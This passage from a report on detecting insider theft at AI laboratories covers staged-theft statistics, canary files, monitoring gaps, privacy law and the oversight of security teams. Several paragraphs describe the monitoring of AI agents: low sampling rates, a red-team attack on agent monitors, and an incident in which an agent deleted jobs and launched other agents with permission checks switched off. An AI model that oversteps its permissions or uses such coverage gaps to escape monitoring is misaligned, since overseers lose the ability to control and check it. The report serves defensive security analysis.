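| The exercise above | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| An exercise five times as large | 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

A perfect score leaves doubt too. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − *m*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

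*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A laboratory that catches all 20 staged thefts could still be missing one theft in seven. To lower this upper bound on its miss rate to 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59, and to lower it to 1%, 299 out of 299. Few laboratories will stage 299 thefts, so few are likely to be able to show a miss rate below 1%.

The evidence for each type of theft is weaker still. Even with all four dummy checkpoints caught, the monitoring could plausibly miss up to 53% of bulk copying attempts.

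Overall recall also depends on the mix of bulk and slow copying in the test. If investigators catch all of 10 bulk copies and 4 of 10 slow ones, overall recall is 70%. But if four out of five real thieves copy slowly, recall on real thefts would be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40%, or 52%. Nobody knows the real mix, so a laboratory should report recall for each type separately and let readers apply their own weights.

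These formulas assume that the cases are independent. If one volunteer copies the same file 20 times in a week, that is closer to one test than to 20, because a single broken sensor would miss every copy. The 980 events in Facade's test came from only 15 volunteers, so the table uses 15.

### Who should design the thefts

A detection team that designs its own exercise will tend to choose thefts it has already thought about and probably written rules for. It also knows which machines send logs and is unlikely to stage a theft on one that doesn't. The exercise then measures how well the rules catch the thefts they were written to catch. In Canale's simulation, the tuned rules missed most attacks of types written after the tuning.

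thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's assessment of eight ways in which a misaligned model could do serious harm. Showing that a company has dealt with eight listed dangers counts for much only if nobody had those eight in mind when building the defences.

According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. A laboratory could have a separate team or an outside firm write the test cases and keep half of them secret for the next exercise. Researchers can also write good cases because they know which files are worth stealing and how their colleagues normally move them.

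Even so, the result is probably an upper bound. Volunteers know they won't lose their jobs, and few will spend months planning how to avoid notice, as a determined thief might.

### Canary files and decoy systems

A canary file is a decoy that nobody needs for work, such as an invented training recipe in a folder of real ones. A honeypot is a decoy machine or storage area. A decoy can also be a password or access key that gives no access but raises an alert if anyone tries it. The alert can still work after the file containing the password or key has left the laboratory.

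Canaries avoid most of the base-rate problem because honest staff rarely open them. If curious or careless staff open one ten times a year and the year's one thief also opens one, 1 alert in 11 is real, compared with 1 in 15,600 for the imaginary laboratory's original monitor.

A thief may never open a canary. If five of the 500 documents in a folder are canaries, someone who copies the whole folder will take all five, and someone who takes 50 documents at random has a 41% chance of taking at least one. An engineer who takes three documents that she wrote herself will take none. Canaries are therefore useful for detecting people who browse or copy in bulk, but do little against insiders who steal their own team's work.

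Software causes most of the false alarms. Search indexers, backup programs and virus scanners open every document they cover. If an indexer reads 200 canaries every night, it produces 73,000 harmless accesses a year. The laboratory has to exempt the indexer's account from alerts, but it should do so only for reads from the indexer's own machine, since an insider might otherwise use that account. The laboratory should also set up an alert for when the internal AI assistant uses a canary to answer a question. Otherwise, an employee could read the canary through the assistant while the file log shows only the indexer.

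AI agents are harder to exempt. A researcher who asks a coding agent to summarise a large repository may set off every canary in it without knowing they exist. Telling agents which files to avoid would reveal the canaries to anyone who can question an agent. It is better to keep canaries out of repositories that agents routinely read in full, and to record the agent's session and the researcher's instructions with each alert. If the researcher asked for a summary of one project and the agent opened a canary in another, the alert is worth investigating even though she has done nothing wrong.

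The evidence for decoys comes mainly from experiments. In *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011) used two user studies to work out how to place decoy documents to catch someone using another person's account. Such an intruder has to search for valuable files, whereas an insider often knows where they are. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues (2021) had more than 130 professional testers attack a network and found that decoy machines hindered them. These testers were also acting as outsiders. Anthropic listed honeypots among its monitoring measures in May 2025 but gave no figures on how often anyone touches them or for what reasons.

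### Failures that raise no alarm

The most dangerous gaps in monitoring look the same as good behaviour, because a laptop that has stopped sending records produces no alerts.

A sensor may stop working when its licence or certificate expires. To detect this, the laboratory can have each sensor send a harmless test record every day and raise an alert when one doesn't arrive. It can also compare records from different sources. If the identity system shows that an employee logged in yesterday but her laptop sent no file records, the gap is probably not due to her being away, and the laptop's sensor may have stopped.

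Rules also fail silently. A rule that watches one storage folder stops raising alerts once the team moves its checkpoints elsewhere. Somebody should list the rules that have raised no alert in 90 days and test each one with a dummy file that should trigger it.

Exempted people are a bigger problem because they often have the most access. Administrators may exempt themselves, senior staff or the engineers who build the monitoring. If 5% of accounts are exempt and the referee picks 20 volunteers at random, the chance that at least one is exempt is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Checking the full list of accounts for exemptions is more reliable and takes less work.

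A gap in monitoring contributed to an incident described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. An agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Nobody was logging the AI use of the employee who had set the task. Old instructions that nobody had revisited then caused the employee's agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring did not cover those agents either.

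Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, according to ai.rud.is, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Deletion is also unusually easy to notice, whereas every job would have kept running if the agent had copied files.

New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. But Anthropic admitted, as quoted by thezvi, that its monitoring "still doesn’t cover all employees and all usage within clusters with very sensitive resources". That report covers events up to mid-July. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended the monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models, and that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. It has not published how many uses remain uncovered.

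Monitoring can also nominally cover an activity while checking almost none of it. Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the more consequential commands from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. Sampling records independently at 0.2% gives a 2% chance of checking any part of an incident that leaves 10 records, and an 86% chance for one that leaves 1,000. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk took place in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

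Sometimes one fault disables both a control and the evidence that it is off. From May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to read for eleven months, during which about 133 million exchanges took place. Anthropic had kept transcripts, searched them afterwards, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It could not do this for the deleted jobs, which is a good reason to store raw records separately from the alerts that software derives from them.

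### A checklist for an outside assessor

An assessor needs evidence that the controls work, not just a list of them. Security certificates provide limited evidence, because auditors for such standards don't measure what share of thefts a company would catch. Anthropic holds several certificates, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, and xAI cited two recognised security standards in its complaint about Li.

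Anthropic has published more than its competitors, so the table compares each request with Anthropic's disclosures. The entries come mostly from the company's May 2025 security report and from ai.rud.is's account of its August 2026 report.

| What to ask for | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| Share of staff, devices and clusters that send logs, with every exemption | Sampling rates for AI agents and an admission that coverage is incomplete, but no figures for staff |
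| Results of staged thefts by type, and who designed them | That it runs red-team exercises and penetration tests, but no recall for thefts by staff |
| Time to detection and time to response | Times for a few incidents |
| Canary alerts, and how many were harmless | That it uses honeypots |
| Open exceptions, with owners and end dates | A plan to reduce exceptions and track how quickly staff resolve them |
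| Alerts raised and alerts read | About 50 transcripts a week for AI agents, and nothing for staff |
| Problems found by outsiders, and which remain open | That audits led to "important suggestions", without saying what they were |

No AI laboratory appears to have published a measurement of how often its monitoring catches theft by its own employees. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of unmonitored clusters would be very useful to a thief. But a laboratory could publish how many thefts it staged and how many it caught. A total such as 14 out of 20 would help a thief very little, because it wouldn't reveal which methods worked.

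When details must stay secret, an assessment depends heavily on what the assessor is allowed to see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews. Reviewers who only read a company's report cannot discover a missing log that the company has overlooked.

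An assessor with access to the systems can check for missing logs in an afternoon by choosing ten accounts at random and asking to see each one's records for the previous Tuesday. If a fifth of accounts have missing logs, there is an 89% chance that the sample will include at least one of them.

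## Legal duties, privacy and the trust of staff

A laboratory that monitors its staff too little may break a commitment to a regulator or lose its trade secrets, but if it monitors them too much, it may break privacy law and drive away the researchers it depends on. Most of the law on monitoring staff is older than large language models, and no court appears to have applied it to an AI laboratory's insider detection.

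### Duties to protect weights and secrets

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The act therefore covers insiders, but it doesn't prescribe specific controls. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

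The duty holds a company only to what it chose to write, so a laboratory that promised little can comply by doing little. A laboratory has probably broken the law if it promised to monitor every machine holding weights and then left out a cluster. The reporting rule is also narrow, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A researcher who copied an unreleased model for a competitor would normally not trigger a report. The act doesn't mention algorithmic insights.

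The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Its security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks signatories for:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights of unreleased models
- alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to the weights
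- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- periodic "personnel integrity testing"

The chapter doesn't define integrity testing. Staged thefts by volunteers would arguably count, and would harm trust less than tempting employees who don't know about the test.

A signatory must also name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. The glossary, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, gives senior managers and senior researchers as examples of insiders. It therefore includes the people Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's own standard leaves out. The Code lets companies phase in measures as models become more capable, so Anthropic could argue that it complies.

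The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies can comply with the underlying law, the EU AI Act, in other ways, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it explains why to the EU's AI Office.

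Trade secret law protects algorithmic insights if the owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Courts look at confidentiality agreements, access limits, labels on documents and what the company does when people leave, but they don't demand perfection. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), an American appeals court weighed the costs and benefits of secrecy measures, and recognised that stricter secrecy also makes a company less productive. EU law similarly requires reasonable steps under the circumstances. Neither American nor EU law requires behavioural anomaly detection, but if a laboratory collects logs and never reads them, a defendant could argue that its measures were not reasonable.

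The White House added little to companies' legal duties in September 2026. Six companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes controls over what models do but does not mention staff, and notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The executive order of the same day told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Basu (2026) also reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions insider risk only as a condition on the government's own access to models that companies volunteer for assessment.

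### Limits on monitoring

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal ground to process data about its staff. Consent rarely works, because an employee can't freely refuse her employer. Most employers rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their need for the data against the employee's rights. They usually have to assess the risks to staff in writing before monitoring them systematically. The regulation also restricts letting software alone make decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

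In 2020 the Hamburg data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million. Managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had recorded details of employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and up to 50 managers could read the notes. Staff found out when a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for a few hours. A laboratory's insider risk files could leak in the same way.

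The leading judgment on reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had set up a chat account for customers at his employer's request. The employer recorded his messages for just over a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of company equipment. The court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. It told national courts to ask:

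- whether the employer gave notice before monitoring began
- how far the monitoring went, and whether it covered content or only traffic
- what reasons justified it
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- what safeguards existed

Most theft detectors do fairly well on this test, because they count bytes and destinations without reading messages. Recording the questions staff ask an internal AI assistant is harder to justify, because it captures the content of what they write.

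Secret monitoring can be lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras aimed at supermarket cashiers for ten days, because the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft and the recording was limited in time and place. A laboratory could use that reasoning to defend close, unannounced monitoring of one suspect for a week, but it would be a poor defence of monitoring 2,000 people unannounced all year.

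In Germany, an elected works council has a right of co-determination over any technical system capable of monitoring employees' behaviour. A laboratory with a works council in its Munich office therefore can't switch on the detector it uses in San Francisco without first seeking the council's agreement. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Negotiation may take months, but it produces a written agreement on purposes and limits, which would also help answer the questions from *Bărbulescu*.

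The EU AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. A detector that scores each person against a baseline very likely meets the Act's definition of an AI system, while a rule that blocks uploads above 100 gigabytes probably does not. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

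These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) confirms the amendment and gives 2028 as the expected date for the act to take full effect. Mills adds that a company that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the heavier duties of a provider. A laboratory that prompts a general model to judge employees' logs could be in that position.

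Since February 2025, EU law has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance counts typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the wording of a message. INSA recommends that organisations consider watching for disengaged employees, and describes sentiment analysis as a way to do so. Sentiment analysis may be legal in the EU if the software analyses only text, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

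California's privacy law has covered employees since 2023, so staff can ask what data their employer holds about them. Regulations adopted in September 2025 add rules on automated technology that replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including suspension and dismissal. Employers already using it have until 1 January 2027 to give notice, explain the technology on request and, in many cases, offer an opt-out or a human appeal. These rules don't cover a decision if someone involved in making it understands the technology's output, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently. The regulations separately require a risk assessment before an employer uses systematic observation to infer things such as an employee's reliability or behaviour.

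### Turning the rules into steps

A laboratory with staff in several countries will find it simplest to adopt one procedure that meets the strictest rules. The imaginary laboratory with 2,000 staff might use the following procedure.

| Step | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| Notice | Tells staff and contractors which logs it keeps, who reads them and what can follow, but not the alert thresholds |
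| Written purpose | Limits use to theft and security breaches, and forbids use in performance reviews |
| Minimal collection | Records file names, bytes and destinations by default, and opens content only within a case |
| Retention limits | Deletes detailed logs after a fixed period unless a case needs them |
| Human review | Requires an investigator and a lawyer to examine independent records before any sanction |
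| Appeal | Lets the employee see the evidence and answer it before someone who took no part in the case |

Log retention is the most awkward of these. France's data protection authority generally recommends keeping security logs for six months to a year, but Google would have needed about 19 months of logs to find Ding's first upload. The laboratory could delete detailed records after a year and keep only monthly totals for each person and outside account for another two years. The totals would show a slow theft without keeping a detailed record of everyone's work, though the laboratory would need to document why it keeps the totals that long.

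The written purpose matters because people will be tempted to use the logs for other things. A manager who learns that the security team's logs show when everyone starts work will eventually ask for the data. Once she gets it, every employee has a reason to avoid being logged, including the honest ones whose normal behaviour the baselines depend on.

Human review should be rigorous because nearly all alerts are false. Suspending someone's access counts as a sanction, but briefly pausing a transfer does not. When investigators clear an employee, they should remove the alert from the employee's risk history, or harmless alerts will accumulate until the employee looks dangerous.

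### How monitoring affects staff

No published study examines how monitoring affects staff at AI laboratories, and most research on workplace monitoring concerns employers who track performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 independent samples totalling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and monitoring of every form was associated with more stress. Workers had better attitudes where employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

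An earlier meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) covered 70 samples and also looked at misconduct. Monitored workers broke rules slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.09, which means monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in misconduct. The correlation also can't show which came first, since employers may monitor more closely where people already misbehave.

In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that the monitored ones reported more unapproved breaks, deliberate slow work and theft of equipment. To test whether monitoring caused such behaviour, they gave 200 people tasks with an opportunity to cheat and told half of them that they were under surveillance. The people under surveillance cheated more. They were also more likely to hold the person in charge responsible for their behaviour,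 and the researchers concluded that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions. The effect was smaller among people who felt fairly treated.

The best evidence on the other side is *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), which studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Detectable theft fell by 22% and revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour. The software searched for specific patterns of theft in sales records that the restaurants already kept. This is closer to a laboratory's file monitoring than to counting keystrokes, but a waiter who pockets small sums is easier to deter than an engineer who expects millions from a competitor.

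Staff may also object more to monitoring by AI than by a person. Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments with nearly 1,200 people in total. In one, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI system supposedly monitored them. More than 30% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person, and the AI group produced fewer ideas. People minded the AI less when they believed it was there to help them improve. Security monitoring can't offer that, but a laboratory can have a person make the first contact about an alert, with a polite question.

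These studies support open, narrow monitoring around weights and sensitive projects. They provide little evidence about its effect on recruitment, which may matter more at a laboratory because a leading researcher who dislikes the monitoring can usually find another job within weeks.

### Nationality and foreign ties

Some governments put pressure on people who work at AI companies. According to Constantin, Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges its citizens to assist intelligence work, and an employee whose parents live under an authoritarian government may find it hard to refuse that government's request. Ding applied to a Chinese talent programme, and a Saudi royal was allegedly trying to recruit Alfozan. A security team that ignored all this would miss relevant information.

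Nationality is nevertheless a very weak predictor. Suppose 400 of the imaginary laboratory's 2,000 staff are citizens of one country, and each is five times as likely to steal as anyone else. With one theft a year on average:

1,600 × *r* + 400 × 5*r* = 1, so *r* = 1 in 3,600

Each of the 400 then has a 1 in 720 chance of stealing in a given year. Extra scrutiny would fall on 719 innocent people for every thief, and the other 1,600 staff would still commit 44% of thefts. The factor of five is invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real one.

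Singling out staff by nationality may also be illegal. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination by national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs that need a government security clearance. A separate immigration statute bans much discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing. Export rules can require a licence before certain foreign nationals see controlled technology, so a laboratory may have to record citizenship for that purpose, but the rules are not a general excuse for discrimination. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a claim that its export checks discriminated against non-citizens. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the law treats nationality as part of race.

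The effect on staff could be worse than the legal cost. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to stop economic espionage but brought many cases against academics, several of which collapsed. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer, and not everyone who thinks about leaving does. Still, if a laboratory drove even a few of its best researchers to a foreign competitor, they would take its algorithmic insights with them.

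The better policy is to ask everyone about specific conflicts of interest, such as a second job, money from a foreign government or an approach from a recruiter, and to act on the answers. American security clearances use a somewhat similar approach, in which adjudicators consider whether a particular relationship creates a risk of pressure and what would reduce that risk. A laboratory should also give staff a confidential way to report that someone is threatening their family, and promise that they won't lose their jobs for reporting it, because employees who expect suspicion will keep the threat secret.

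A detector that leaves out nationality can still discriminate by it, because foreign logins, languages and trips home can stand in for it. The laboratory can check for this by comparing false alerts between groups. If staff from one country get three times as many as colleagues with the same jobs, some input is probably standing in for nationality.

### Researchers who gather evidence of danger

Suppose a researcher believes that her laboratory has hidden a dangerous test result. On a Saturday she opens another team's evaluation records, which she has never read before, and copies 40 of them to a personal account. A detector would register the access outside her project and the transfer to a personal account, but logs cannot record her motive.

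Suppose an employee copies confidential files to her personal account to support a report of wrongdoing. The company has good reason to treat her like anyone else who copies such files, because any thief could claim to be a whistleblower and the files can leak whatever her motive. But a report without documents is easy to ignore, and she may fear that the company will delete the evidence. An investigation can also be a pretext for firing a critic. Honest staff set off false alerts too, so a manager looking for a reason would find one in almost anyone's record.

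OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's protection against theft of its secrets. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers, and told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure. Outsiders can't tell who is right, which is a reason to settle in advance who decides cases where a suspected leaker has also criticised the company.

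SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious public danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

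The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. It has no provision on reports to journalists or on how an employee may collect evidence. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Copying files to a personal account is separate from disclosing them, and American courts tend to ask whether the employee took only what was reasonably necessary for the report.

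In one such case, Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a California bank, copied confidential files that he said were evidence of wrongdoing, and the bank sued him. In 2017 a federal judge refused to reject his whistleblower defences before trial, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million. EU law is clearer, in that a person who makes a protected report isn't liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Since August 2026 this protection has also covered reports of AI Act violations. The Code of Practice lists a no-retaliation policy as one sign of a healthy company.

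Some precautions make it harder to turn monitoring against such people:

- Secure the files first and decide about the person later.
- Have a lawyer outside the employee's management line check for a past or planned report before any sanction, and compare the case with how the laboratory treated similar copying.
- Forbid managers from requesting a search of a named person's logs unless an independent record already points to a breach.
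- Run the anonymous channel outside the monitored network. If the laptop records every page an employee visits, the channel isn't anonymous.
- Provide a sealed store, held by an outside law firm, where staff can deposit documents that they fear may disappear.

With the sealed store, an honest researcher has much less need to use a personal account. Model weights are easier to handle. Hardly any report of danger requires a copy of the model, so the laboratory can block transfers of weights whatever the motive.

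These precautions are also a reason not to use the sentiment analysis that INSA describes. A researcher who is convinced that her employer is reckless is likely to write angrier messages and lose enthusiasm for her work. Software that flags disengagement would rank her among the highest risks before she had copied anything.

### Who checks the monitoring team

Investigators can see what every colleague opens, copies and asks. They also know the thresholds, the exemptions and the canary files, which makes each of them an unusually dangerous insider. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch its staff in "internal risk" roles. No AI laboratory appears to have published who reviews such a team's searches.

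Monitoring teams elsewhere have abused their access. In December 2022 ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok in the United States, admitted that employees investigating leaks had obtained journalists' location data to check whether the journalists had met ByteDance staff. The company dismissed four people. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general told the US Senate of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems, in several cases to spy on partners or former partners. Some cases came to light only because the person responsible confessed.

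Auditors can check whether each search had a proper reason without knowing the detector's thresholds or decoys. The argument against more oversight is that more people would know the secrets, and a thief who learned how the detector works could avoid it. That is a fair concern about thresholds and decoys, but it doesn't apply to checking the reasons for searches.

Software can log each time an investigator opens a named person's record, and store the log where the monitoring team can't change it. It can then list every record opened without an alert or a written request, which should be a short list. An auditor has to read a sample of the rest. Four investigators who between them close 24 cases a day open about 6,000 records a year. If one of them opens ten improperly, using real alerts as a pretext, an auditor who reads a random 5% has a 40% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reading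 20% raises the chance to 89% and takes 200 hours a year at ten minutes a record.

Investigators can also work without names at first. If the queue shows "researcher 1182" until someone decides the case deserves a closer look, nobody can browse it for a former partner or a rival. A second person should approve revealing the name. This protects people less in small groups, because colleagues in a team of five may still guess who it is.

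The auditor should not report to the head of security. In the EU, a data protection officer is a natural choice, because the GDPR forbids employers from dismissing the officer for doing the job. Elsewhere, a board committee could appoint the auditor, much as the September accord proposes for controls over models. The same committee should receive any case that involves an executive or the monitoring team, since investigators can't reasonably be expected to investigate the person who sets their pay.
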